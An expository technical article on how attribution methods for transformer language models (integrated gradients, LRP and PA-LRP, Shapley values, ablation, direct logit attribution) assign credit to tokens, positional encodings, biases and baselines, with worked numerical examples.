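# What counts as the input when a transformer's behavior is attributed to its causes

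## What a transformer computes from, and how attribution divides its output

Attribution divides a neural network's output among its causes. For a single prediction, an attribution method assigns each cause a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. For language models, the causes are usually tokens, the words or pieces of words that software splits a text into before the model processes it. The output is usually a logit, the model's score for one candidate next token. Researchers use these numbers to check which part of a prompt an answer depended on and to find errors and biases.

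A method's attribution domain is the set of causes that can receive credit. If the domain contains only the tokens of the text, the method performs token attribution. This is convenient because people can read tokens, but a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, also computes from their order. "The keys to the cabinet" and "The cabinet to the keys" contain the same five words, but English grammar calls for "are" after the first and "is" after the second. The difference comes from word order, which is not a property of any single word.

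### From tokens to logits

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation in a decoder, a transformer that predicts each token from the ones before it. The model first looks up a fixed-width vector for each token in an embedding matrix. In the standard design, a token's identity enters only at this lookup. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the running sum at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

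GPT-2 and similar models also add a vector that depends only on position, so the stream begins as a token embedding plus a position embedding (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). Most newer models instead encode token order inside the attention step, either by rotating vectors through an angle that grows with position or by subtracting a penalty that grows with distance. All of these methods are called positional encoding.

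Before each block, the model normalizes the stream. Layer normalization takes a vector $z$ and returns

$$\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}\odot\gamma+\beta .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, and the gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ are learned parameters. Llama 2 uses a variant called RMSNorm, which skips the centering and divides by the root mean square. In both versions, how much the step scales a token's embedding depends on everything else in the stream at that point.

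An attention block then moves information between positions. It consists of several heads. At position $i$, a head compares the stream there with the stream at every position $j\le i$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up transformed vectors in proportion to the weights:

$$\text{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,x_jW_{OV},\qquad a_i=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_iW_{QK}X_{\le i}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

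$W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}$ are learned matrices, $X_{\le i}$ stacks the vectors up to position $i$, and $d_h$ is the width of the head. The condition $j\le i$ is the causal mask, which hides later tokens. The mask also makes attention depend on position, because the softmax divides its weight among three tokens at the third position and three hundred at the three-hundredth, whatever those tokens are. In GPT-2 the projections also include bias vectors, constants that the model adds regardless of the text.

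The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It computes $g(xW_{in}+b_{in})W_{out}+b_{out}$, where $g$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. Ferrando and colleagues omit both biases from their equations, and Llama, PaLM and OLMo have neither. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the vector of logits, and some models add a final bias to it.

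| Step | Text data other than token identity | Fixed parameters | Quantities computed on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Position, if the model adds position vectors | Table of position vectors | |
| Normalization, before each block and at the end | | Gain; bias in layer normalization | Mean and standard deviation, or root mean square |
| Attention | Order, through rotations or distance penalties; number of visible tokens, through the mask | Projection biases in some models | Attention weights |
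| Feed-forward | | Two biases in some models | Neuron activations |
| Unembedding | | Output bias in some models | |

Order and length are inputs in the ordinary sense, because they vary with the text just as tokens do. A user who rearranges a prompt changes the order while keeping every token. Position vectors belong in two columns of the table, because training fixes their contents and the text determines which ones the model uses.

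Biases and gains are the same for every text, but only biases have their own term in the attribution sum. A bias adds something even when the incoming vector is zero, while a gain only multiplies what arrives, like an ordinary weight. The BOS token, a beginning-of-sequence marker that many models place before every text, is a token, but like a parameter it stays the same from text to text.

Attention weights and normalization statistics are mediators, meaning quantities through which a cause acts. The text and the parameters determine their values. The token "keys" influences the logit for "are" partly by changing how much later positions attend to it. An attribution that credits "keys" with its whole influence and also credits the attention weight counts the same effect twice. A method may instead assign credit to the values at a different depth in the network. The credits of all values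 at the input can add up to the logit, and so can the credits of all values in the tenth layer, but both totals describe the same amount, so adding them together would count it twice.

Researchers do intervene on mediators. In activation patching, which Ferrando and colleagues also cover, they replace an internal value during the forward pass with zero, an average, or the value from another prompt, and measure how the output changes. The experiment shows how strongly the output depends on that value, but not which feature of the text produced it.

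### How the main methods divide a logit

An attribution has completeness if its credits add up to the quantity it is meant to explain. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives two versions of this property. The credits may sum to the output $f(x)$, or to the difference $f(x)-f(x')$, where $x'$ is a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the causes. With $d$ causes, completeness gives one equation in $d$ unknowns, so it does not determine how the total is divided among them.

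Two toy functions show how the methods differ. One is a linear layer, $f=3x_1+x_2+2$, whose inputs stand for two tokens. When both inputs are 1, the output is 6, including 2 from the bias. The other is a product, $f=x_1x_2$, again with both inputs equal to 1. It has the same form as an attention weight times a value, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) use it as a running example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

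Gradient times input takes the derivative of the output with respect to each token's embedding and multiplies it, entry by entry, by the embedding. In the linear layer the credits are 3 and 1, and their sum is 2 less than the output. In the product the credits are 1 and 1, and their sum is twice the output. Sarpong and Commey write that the method is complete only when $f$ is linear. That is slightly too strict, because the method is also complete for bias-free networks of ReLU units, which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero.

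Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, adds up gradients along the straight line from a baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i=\Delta_i\int_0^1 \partial_i f(x'+t\,\Delta)\,dt,\qquad \Delta=x-x' .$$

Here $\partial_i f$ is the derivative of the output with respect to entry $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The credits sum exactly to $f(x)-f(x')$. In the linear layer with a baseline of zero, the credits are again 3 and 1, but they now account for the full quantity to explain, which is 4 because the baseline output of 2 is subtracted. In the product, the baseline $(0,0)$ gives each factor a credit of ½, while the baseline $(1,0)$ gives credits of 0 and 1, and both pairs sum to the full difference in output. For text, the 2017 paper suggests the zero embedding as a baseline.

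Relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit and passes it backward, layer by layer. Take a linear layer with outputs $z_j=\sum_i x_iw_{ij}+b_j$. If credit $R_j$ has arrived at each output, the epsilon rule assigns to input $i$

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j .$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Each input receives credit in proportion to what it added to $z_j$. The denominator includes the bias but the numerators don't, so the inputs don't receive the bias's share. In the linear layer, the tokens receive 3 and 1, and the remaining 2 is the bias's share. In this family, completeness is called conservation.

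LRP needs further rules for attention and normalization, and these differ between versions. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares a version that treats attention weights as constants with *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024). AttnLRP splits the credit for each product equally between the attention weight and the value, then passes the weight's half back through the softmax. Both versions treat the normalization scale as a constant.

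Ablation removes or replaces one cause and records how far the output falls. With zero as the replacement, the credits in the linear layer are 3 and 1. In the product they are 1 and 1, since the loss of either factor destroys the whole output. Shapley values repair the total by averaging a cause's effect over every order in which the causes could arrive:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

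Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ causes, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the causes in $S$ are present, minus the output when none are. Each factor of the product now receives ½. Computing exact values takes $2^d$ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible for more than 20 causes, so in practice software samples a few of the orders.

Direct logit attribution has a different domain, the model's own components. The last state of the residual stream is the sum of the starting embedding and every block's output, so *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes the logit of a token $w$ as

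$$\text{logit}_w=\sum_l \text{attn}^{l}\,U_w+\sum_l \text{ffn}^{l}\,U_w+x^0U_w ,$$

where $U_w$ is the unembedding column for $w$, and every term is one component's credit. This equation passes over the final normalization. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes the normalization in its formula for the output and still calls the logit a linear function of the summed layer outputs. Strictly, the claim holds only if one treats the last $\sigma$ as a constant, and even then the normalization's $\beta$ adds a constant of its own.

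Direct logit attribution measures what *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) calls the direct effect of a component, so it misses the component's effects through later layers and can mislead. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) presents a four-layer model in which later components erase what earlier ones wrote to the residual stream. The method then gives an earlier component large credit for a contribution that later layers cancel.

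### Five treatments of a source that is not a token

Every method does something with biases, positions and normalization statistics, whether or not its domain includes them. There are five possibilities.

1. Leave it out. The source affects the output and the accounting has no place for it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, ignore biases and layer normalization to keep their algebra simple. Integrated gradients leaves out the bias of the linear layer by a subtler route: the bias is present at the baseline too, so it cancels, and the question shrinks from explaining 6 to explaining 4.

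2. Freeze it. The method takes the value from the forward pass and treats it as a constant from then on. Attention weights and normalization statistics often receive this treatment. In the product, freezing $x_1$ sends the whole credit of 1 to $x_2$. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) acknowledges that an explanation of this kind is conditional on the attention pattern that occurred, so it cannot account for the pattern itself. The choice has measurable consequences. Arras and colleagues took sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject and counted how often the subject was among the two tokens with the most credit. On Llama-3.2-1B, LRP with frozen attention scored 0.690 and AttnLRP 0.884. On GPT-2 small the order reversed, 0.738 against 0.705, and the authors could not say why. The score also takes for granted that the model relies on the subject.

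3. Let it absorb credit. Credit arrives at the source and stops there. As Arras and colleagues point out, the token credits of LRP equal the logit only if all biases are zero. Achtibat and colleagues regard the absorbed credit as preserved, since one can picture a bias as an extra neuron whose value is always one. A heatmap of tokens has no cell for that neuron, however. The token credits may even match those of a method that leaves the bias out: Wang and colleagues note that the epsilon rule equals gradient times input up to a scaling factor, if one disregards $\varepsilon$. The gain is in the bookkeeping, because the backward pass can record that 2 units stopped at the bias.

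4. Spread its credit over the tokens. Dividing the bias's 2 units equally turns 3 and 1 into 4 and 2. Achtibat and colleagues also describe "omitting" the bias, which means dividing by the sum of the inputs' contributions without it. Despite the name, this too is a way of spreading, since the tokens receive 4.5 and 1.5 and share the full 6 between them. Wang and colleagues devote a whole class of their survey to gradient methods that distribute bias contributions over the input features. The total comes out right, at the price of crediting tokens with an amount that the layer would have produced without them.

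5. Give it an entry of its own. The linear layer's list becomes 3, 1 and 2, and the reader sees all three numbers. For biases the algebra is easy. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can fold them into the weights by adding a dimension that is always one, and such a dimension can receive credit like any other. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) makes the case for attribution to position. An entry for a mediator is harder to justify, because the tokens' credits would have to shrink by the same amount to avoid counting their influence twice.

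One method can combine several of these treatments. For example, the version of LRP that freezes attention also freezes the normalization scale, but lets biases absorb credit. In a model that adds position vectors to token embeddings, the treatment of position depends on where the backward pass ends. If it ends just after the addition, each token's credit includes the credit for its position. If it continues to the token embedding, the position vector absorbs its share, as a bias would.

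## What stays fixed when a token is removed

Integrated gradients, Shapley values and ablation all need a baseline, and for text the user has to choose one. If the baseline blanks out every word but keeps the word order, the BOS token and the model's biases, those three cannot receive any attribution.

In integrated gradients, each credit contains the factor $x_i-x'_i$, so an entry with the same value in the input and the baseline gets zero credit. For Shapley values, Sarpong and Commey list the same property as an axiom called missingness. The credits do not include the output at the baseline, $f(x')$. Lundberg and Lee (2017) call this output the base value in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, a family of Shapley methods. In SHAP, the base value is the model's average prediction, the best guess before seeing any feature of the input. In Shapley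 terms, it is the output of the empty coalition.

A base value can combine a model's bias with the contribution of an average input, and a reader who sees only the total can't separate the two. For a linear model $f=\sum_j w_jx_j+b$ with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give feature $j$ the credit $w_j(x_j-E[x_j])$, where $E[x_j]$ is the feature's average. For the credits and the base value to add up to $f(x)$, the base value must be $b+\sum_j w_jE[x_j]$. Lundberg and Lee give it as $b$, which is correct only if $\sum_j w_jE[x_j]$ is zero.

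*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the credits can be read as shares of the output itself. The baseline should also carry no signal. The paper defends using the zero embedding, which is not a valid text, by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. However, its experiment on a translation model zeroes every embedding except those of the start and end markers. The markers therefore get zero credit for every translated word, however much the model relies on them.

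### The same output under two baselines

Suppose an attention head reads two tokens with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and the matrices after it multiply by 2. The model adds a position number $p$ to each token's embedding $e$, and there is one bias:

$$f=0.75\cdot 2\,(e_1+p_1)+0.25\cdot 2\,(e_2+p_2)+b .$$

Let $e_1=1$, $p_1=0.4$, $e_2=3.2$, $p_2=-0.4$ and $b=0.7$. The first position contributes $1.5\cdot1.4=2.1$ and the second contributes $0.5\cdot2.8=1.4$, so the output is $2.1+1.4+0.7=4.2$. With the attention weights frozen, the function is linear, so integrated gradients, Shapley values and ablation all give the same credits for a given baseline.

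| Baseline | Token 1 | Token 2 | Base value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings at zero, positions kept | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Embeddings and positions at zero | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The second token has the larger attribution under one baseline and the first token under the other, although the model, the text and the output are the same. The reversal comes entirely from the position terms, which add 0.6 at the first token and subtract 0.2 at the second. These amounts are included in the base value along with the bias if the baseline keeps the positions, and in the tokens' attributions if it zeroes them. Listing every term separately gives 1.5 and 1.6 for the embeddings, 0.6 and −0.2 for the positions, and 0.7 for the bias.

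*Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial for the attribution software library Captum, applies two such baselines to a prediction by BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once. The tutorial uses a copy of BERT further trained to mark the answer to a question within a passage. Given the question "What is important to us?", the model correctly marks "to include, empower and support humans of all kinds".

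The first baseline replaces every word with the padding token, a filler that software uses to bring texts to equal length. It keeps the opening marker, the separators and the position numbers, and the attention mask still lets the model attend to the padding. Integrated gradients then gives the most credit for the start of the answer to "what" and "important" in the question. A second run also sets every position number to 0 and computes separate credits for word embeddings and position embeddings. The most credit among the words and punctuation now goes to "it" and a comma, and "what" drops out of the top five. The second run also resets the labels that distinguish question from passage and measures credit at an earlier step, so the baseline isn't the only difference between the runs.

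For the end of the answer, the last word, "kinds", scores 0.49 as a word and 0.85 as a position. The tutorial rescales each list separately, so the two scores are not comparable and don't show that the word's position mattered more. The baseline gives every token position number 0, which is the position of the first token rather than an absence of position. The first token's own position can therefore never receive credit.

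Users also fix parts of a text on purpose. In Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, the prompt describes a man named Dave, using a template with slots for name, city, state, occupation and pronoun. Only the five inserted values can receive credit for the hobbies the model lists. The template's words "personal interests include" surely have a large effect on the output, but they receive no credit because they are present in every comparison.

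### References for Shapley values

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that Shapley values can be applied to a model in several ways, with very different results. They have a reputation as the one correct way to divide credit among causes, because a theorem shows that no other division satisfies a short list of axioms. But the theorem takes the output for each subset of causes as given, so someone still has to define the model's output when part of its input is missing.

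In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) trace many of the differences to the reference inputs that supply a method's substitute values. They prove that if a method draws references from a distribution independently of the features that stay, its credits are the average of the credits against each single reference. In their loan example, a model estimated one rejected applicant's risk of default at 0.28. When the applicant was compared with all applications, whose average estimated risk was 0.14, credit score, income and debt ratio each received a credit of 0.00. When the applicant was compared only with accepted applications, whose average was 0.05, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts received the most credit in both comparisons, but only the second showed that the other three features had counted against the applicant.

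Averaging can also hide a cause. In a model of bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had an average credit of only 3 in a prediction of 210 rentals, even though it had the largest credit, in absolute terms, against more than 60% of the individual references. The hour raised the prediction against some references and lowered it against others, so its credits nearly canceled. A token's position could have an average credit near zero for the same reason.

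### Deletion, masking and replacement

The practical ways to remove a token from a text all keep the model's parameters and the identities of the other tokens fixed. The model recomputes its attention weights and normalization statistics on the altered text. The methods differ in how they affect token order and text length.

| Operation | Positions of the other tokens | Tokens available to attention | What fills the gap |
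|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Later tokens move up by one | One fewer | Nothing |
| Attention mask | Unchanged | One fewer | Nothing |
| Mask or padding token | Unchanged | Same number | One fixed embedding |
| Zero embedding | Unchanged | Same number | A zero vector, plus the position vector if the model adds one |
| Averaging over replacements | Unchanged | Same number | Many real tokens in turn |
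| Optimal ablation of the embedding | Unchanged | Same number | A constant fitted to a set of prompts |

Deletion changes the most. Deleting the first token in the example moves the second token into first place, so it takes on $p_1$ instead of $p_2$, and it receives all of the attention. The output is $2(3.2+0.4)+0.7=7.9$, so the first token's credit is $4.2-7.9=-3.7$. An attention mask hides the first token but leaves the second where it was. The output is then $2(3.2-0.4)+0.7=6.3$, and the credit is $-2.1$. The two credits differ by 1.6 only because deletion moves the second token.

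Both credits are negative, whereas the same token received 1.5 or 2.1 when the attention weights were frozen. The first token adds to the output, but it also takes three quarters of the attention away from a token that would have added more. Removing it frees that attention for the other token. In models that encode relative position, deletion also shortens the distance between every token before the gap and every token after it.

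A mask token avoids these shifts but adds its own embedding. If that embedding is $m$ and the attention weights stay at 0.75 and 0.25, the two tokens' credits are $1.5(1-m)$ and $0.5(3.2-m)$. With $m=0.5$ the credits are 0.75 and 1.35, and with $m=-1$ they are 3 and 2.1, so which token gets more credit depends on the mask embedding, which is unrelated to the text.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make a related objection with a thought experiment in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose a classifier learns to label single words as positive or negative, and each word's importance is measured by replacing it with a mask token and comparing the model's outputs. If the mask token never appeared in the training examples, the model's output for it depends largely on chance, such as the random initial weights. Each word's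 importance score then partly reflects that chance, while readers expect it to reflect only what the model learned about the word.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens from the input to BERT and to RoBERTa, a similar model. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and recorded how much accuracy fell. It fell least with mask tokens and attention masks. On a sentiment dataset, zero embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than an attention mask did. Averaging over words that another model proposed was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

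One explanation for the extra losses is that the altered texts are unlike anything in the training data. That may be right, but deletion also removes information, since the text no longer shows where the gaps were. Filling the gaps with proposed words can add false evidence, especially when most of the original text is gone.

Their remedy is to train the model on texts with missing tokens as well as on whole ones. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, but it made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on altered texts and almost erased the differences between operations. It doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model, because retraining produces a different model. Some tokens also stayed fixed throughout their comparison. Four of the six datasets pair a document with a question or claim, and Hase and colleagues never replaced tokens in the question or claim, so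 only the document could receive credit.

### Averaging over possible tokens

A recent method takes its replacements from the language model itself. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the probability of a response $r$ given the full prompt $p$ with its probability when the token at place $\mu$ is unknown:

$$A_\mu=\log\frac{\Pr(r\mid p)}{\sum_{t}\Pr(r\mid p_{\mu\to t})\,\Pr(t\mid p_{-\mu})} .$$

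Here $p_{\mu\to t}$ is the prompt with token $t$ at position $\mu$, $p_{-\mu}$ is the rest of the prompt, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The prompt's length and the positions of the other tokens stay fixed. The method weights each replacement by how well it fits the surrounding text, so implausible replacements have little influence on the result.

The weights limit how high a predictable token can score. The sum includes a term for the actual token, so if the model gives that token probability $q$ from the rest of the prompt, the sum is at least $q\Pr(r\mid p)$ and $A_\mu$ cannot exceed $-\log q$. A token that the context predicts with 90% probability can score at most about 0.11 in natural logarithms. Fixed markers in a chat template are often nearly certain, so they get almost no credit, even if replacing them would make the response much less likely.

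Weights that depend on context have caused a different problem for Shapley values. Merrick and Taly describe a hiring model that recommends every man and no women, in a dataset where all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, SHAP's conditional version gives 0.05 to sex and 0.05 to lifting, although the model ignores lifting. Lifting gets credit because knowing that an applicant lifts well is enough to infer that he is a man. Drawing the missing features independently of the known ones gives 0.10 to sex and 0 to lifting. The score of Shilpika and colleagues avoids this problem because it leaves out one token at a time. If the response does not depend on a token, it is equally likely under every replacement, so the logarithm is zero.

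### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm a prediction. It can delete information that the original value carried. It can also insert misleading information, so that the model treats the text as a different one or ends up in a state that never arose in training. They call the second effect spoofing, and they want to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. To do this they replace a component $A$ of the model with the constant that does the least damage:

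$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;E_{X\sim D}\,L\big(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\big).$$

$M(X)$ is the intact model's output on prompt $X$, and $M_A(X,a)$ is the output when component $A$ is set to $a$ and the rest of the model is unchanged. $L$ measures how far apart the two outputs are, and $D$ is a set of prompts for one task. Li and Janson search for $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the component's average value. In a linear model with squared error, the average is the best constant.

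They tested the method on attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% of the loss caused by replacement with zero and 33.0% of the loss caused by replacement with the average. Like zero and the average, $a^*$ gives the model no information about the individual prompt, so the extra loss from those two replacements must be spoofing. By this measure, spoofing accounted for nearly nine tenths of the typical effect of zero ablation.

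The component can also be a token embedding, in which case a separate position vector would stay in place. However, any component that has the same value in every prompt gets an importance of exactly zero, because $a^*$ can equal that value. The embedding of a BOS token, or a position vector at a fixed place, would get zero even if the model could not work without it. The method is therefore suited to finding what differs between prompts. Completeness does not apply, because the result is an average loss over a task rather than a division of a logit.

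### Difference from a reference and composition of the output

Much of the disagreement over baselines goes away once one separates two questions: why an output differs from a reference, and what contributions make up the output.

People usually ask for explanations of the first kind. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws on social science research that found people explain an event by contrasting it with one that did not happen, as in "Why P rather than Q?". Merrick and Taly accordingly advise users to choose references that fit their question. In the example, someone may ask why the output is 4.2 rather than 1.1, the model's output for blank tokens in the same two places. The right answer is 1.5 for the first token and 1.6 for the second. The bias cancels, so leaving it out is correct for this question.

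Relevance propagation and direct logit attribution break down the whole output, so they include the bias, which makes up 0.7 of the 4.2 total, or a sixth. This matters for explaining why a model gives a common word a high logit on almost any prompt. If the cause is an output bias, comparing two prompts will never reveal it.

The two questions have the same answer when the baseline output is zero. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, guarantee this for a class of networks by removing every bias, so that an all-zero input gives an output of zero. Removing the biases is not enough in a transformer that adds position vectors. If the baseline keeps the positions, the example still has a base value of 0.4 without its bias.

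A baseline can hold something fixed even when its base value is zero. In a transformer that has no biases and encodes order by rotating vectors, setting every embedding to zero leaves nothing to rotate, so the output is zero. The attribution then divides the entire output among the tokens, even though the rotations were in place throughout and helped set the attention weights.

Composition's own weakness is that it depends on how the model happens to store its numbers. Adding 0.4 to every token embedding in the example and subtracting 0.4 from every position number leaves the sums $e+p$ unchanged, so the model gives the same output for every text. But the embeddings' contributions change from 1.5 and 1.6 to 2.1 and 1.8, and the positions now contribute 0 and −0.4. The first token's embedding now contributes more than the second's, when before it contributed less.

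Integrated gradients with a zero-embedding baseline changes in the same way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proves that the method gives equal credits for networks that compute the same function of the embeddings, but that result doesn't apply here because the embeddings themselves have changed. A comparison with a real replacement token is unaffected, because both tokens' embeddings rise by 0.4 and the difference between them stays the same.

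The boundary between position and bias can be moved just as easily. Attention weights sum to one, so if they are held fixed, adding 0.35 to every position number and removing the bias of 0.7 leaves the output unchanged. An entry of 0.6 for the first token's position therefore means that it contributes 0.6 more than a position number of zero would, and no token in any text has a position number of zero.

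## Giving credit to the positional encoding

In *Revisiting LRP* (NeurIPS 2025), Yarden Bakish, Itamar Zimerman, Hila Chefer and Lior Wolf count position as a separate input. Their method, PA-LRP (positional-aware LRP), extends AttnLRP to assign part of the credit to the positional encoding. They argue that all earlier versions of relevance propagation for transformers ignore this encoding, and that the omission violates conservation and loses information about order and structure.

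### Token-position pairs

LRP for transformers normally ends at the token embeddings $E_1,\dots,E_L$, one for each of the $L$ tokens in the text. PA-LRP ends at pairs of token and position:

$$\big(E_i,\;(P_{i,1},\dots,P_{i,K})\big),\qquad i=1,\dots,L .$$

Here $P_{i,k}$ contains the positional values that layer $k$ uses at position $i$, and $K$ is the number of layers. A model that adds position vectors at the input needs only one such entry per token, while a model that encodes order inside the attention step has one per token at every layer. The paper calls these entries sinks because they receive credit but don't pass it on. They are unrelated to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of a model's attention but carry little content.

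With added vectors, the first block receives $z_i=E_i+P_i$, and PA-LRP applies the epsilon rule to this sum, entry by entry:

$$R(P_i)=P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{E_i+P_i+\varepsilon} .$$

The embedding receives the corresponding share, with $E_i$ in front. In the earlier example of an attention head with an output of 4.2, the rule splits the first token's 2.1 into 1.5 for the embedding and 0.6 for the position, and the second token's 1.4 into 1.6 and −0.2. The original transformer computed its position vectors from sines and cosines instead of learning them. PA-LRP treats these vectors as a fixed table, so the backward pass doesn't go through the sines and cosines.

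### Equal shares in a product

Rotary encodings multiply instead of adding, so they need a rule for products, which PA-LRP takes from AttnLRP. For a product of $N$ numbers, Achtibat and colleagues give each factor $1/N$ of the credit, which is its Shapley value with a baseline of zero. The same rule can be derived from a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual values. The expansion credits every factor with the whole product, as gradient times input does, and the derivation then subtracts the excess equally from the factors.

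In an attention head, entry $p$ of the output at position $i$ is $o_{ip}=\sum_j a_{ij}v_{jp}$, where $a_{ij}$ is an attention weight and $v_{jp}$ is part of the value vector at position $j$. AttnLRP divides the credit $R_{ip}$ among the terms of the sum and then halves each term's share:

$$R(a_{ij})=\sum_p \frac{a_{ij}\,v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip}+\varepsilon}\,R_{ip} .$$

The values receive the other half of the credit. The attention score is itself the product of a query vector from the attending position and a key vector from the attended position, and each vector receives half of the score's credit.

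Between the weights and the scores lies the softmax. For scores $x_i$ and weights $s_i$, AttnLRP uses

$$R(x_i)=x_i\Big(R(s_i)-s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Big),$$

which, as Arras and colleagues show, is what gradient times input gives for this step. The rule does not conserve credit. The weights 0.75 and 0.25 in the example could come from scores of 1.10 and 0. The contributions of 2.1 and 1.4 put 1.05 and 0.70 on the two weights, a total of 1.75. The rule then passes −0.29 to the first score and nothing to the second, and a hidden constant absorbs the remaining 2.04. Achtibat and colleagues defend this constant on the ground that a softmax over $N$ zeros returns $1/N$ rather than zero, much as a layer with a bias would. The negative sign makes sense, since a higher first score would take attention away from a token that contributes more per unit of attention.

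CP-LRP, the version of LRP with frozen attention, never applies the softmax rule, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains, so queries, keys and any rotation of them get no credit. PA-LRP's rules for position inside attention therefore need a form of LRP that passes credit through the attention weights, while its rule for added position vectors works with any form. Achtibat and colleagues found that AttnLRP, which passes credit through these weights, explained LLaMA 2-7B better than CP-LRP did. They masked tokens starting from the least relevant, then again starting from the most relevant, and measured the area between the two output curves. AttnLRP scored 2.50 on film reviews and 10.93 on Wikipedia text, compared with 1.72 and 7.85 for CP-LRP.

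### Rotations and distance penalties

A rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. One can write the whole operation at position $i$ as a multiplication by a matrix $T_i$. PA-LRP treats this matrix as a factor in a product and gives it half of what reaches the rotated query $\tilde q_i$ and the rotated key $\tilde k_i$:

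$$R(T_{i,k})=\tfrac12 R(\tilde q_i)+\tfrac12 R(\tilde k_i) .$$

The other halves go to the unrotated query and key, and from there to earlier layers. Each layer applies the same matrix, and PA-LRP keeps a separate entry for each layer $k$.

If the softmax absorbed no credit, half of the credit for an attention head's output would go to the values, a quarter to the rotations, and a quarter to the content of the queries and keys. The rule sets these fractions, so they would be the same in a model that hardly used word order. Llama counts positions from zero, so it rotates the first token's query and key by zero degrees. This rotation changes nothing, yet it receives half of the credit that reaches the query and key, as a rotation at any later position does.

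ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. A token at position $i$ attends to one at an earlier position $j$ with the score $A_{ij}+P_{ij}$, where $P_{ij}=m\,(i-j)$ and the slope $m$ is a negative constant. The epsilon rule gives the penalty its part of the score's credit, $R(P_{ij})$. Because $m$ is a constant, all of this passes to the distance $i-j$. PA-LRP then splits the distance as well, by treating it as the sum of $i$ and $-j$:

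$$R(i)=\frac{i}{i-j}\,R(P_{ij}),\qquad R(j)=\frac{-j}{i-j}\,R(P_{ij}) .$$

The preprint omits the minus sign from the second formula. For tokens at positions 5 and 3, the shares would then be 2.5 and 1.5, which add up to four times the available credit. With the minus sign, they are 2.5 and −1.5, which add up to one.

In its last step, PA-LRP combines everything that belongs to a token into one number. It keeps only the positive entries:

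$$R_i=\sum_d \big[R(E_i)_d\big]^+ +\sum_{k}\sum_{d'}\big[R(P_{i,k})_{d'}\big]^+ ,$$

where $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative values with zero. This step gives up completeness. The four credits in the example, 1.5, 0.6, 1.6 and −0.2, add up to 3.5, but the final map shows 2.1 and 1.6, a total of 3.7. In a real model, where each vector has hundreds or thousands of entries of both signs, the excess can be much larger.

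### Conservation with and without positional entries

*Revisiting LRP* proves that a method for models with added position vectors violates conservation if it ignores the credit of those vectors. In the proof, $R(z_i)$ is the sum of $R(E_i)$ and $R(P_i)$, so the total falls short if one reports only $R(E_i)$. This happens only when a method splits the credit and then discards the positions' share. In the example, a backward pass that stops at $z_i$ gives the two tokens 2.1 and 1.4, which is everything except the bias. Splitting these amounts and discarding the positions' share leaves 1.5 and 1.6, so 0.4 is missing.

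Adding the positional credits back to their tokens gives 2.1 and 1.4 again. So for a model with added vectors, PA-LRP's map differs from one that stops at $z_i$ only because PA-LRP drops negative entries at the end.

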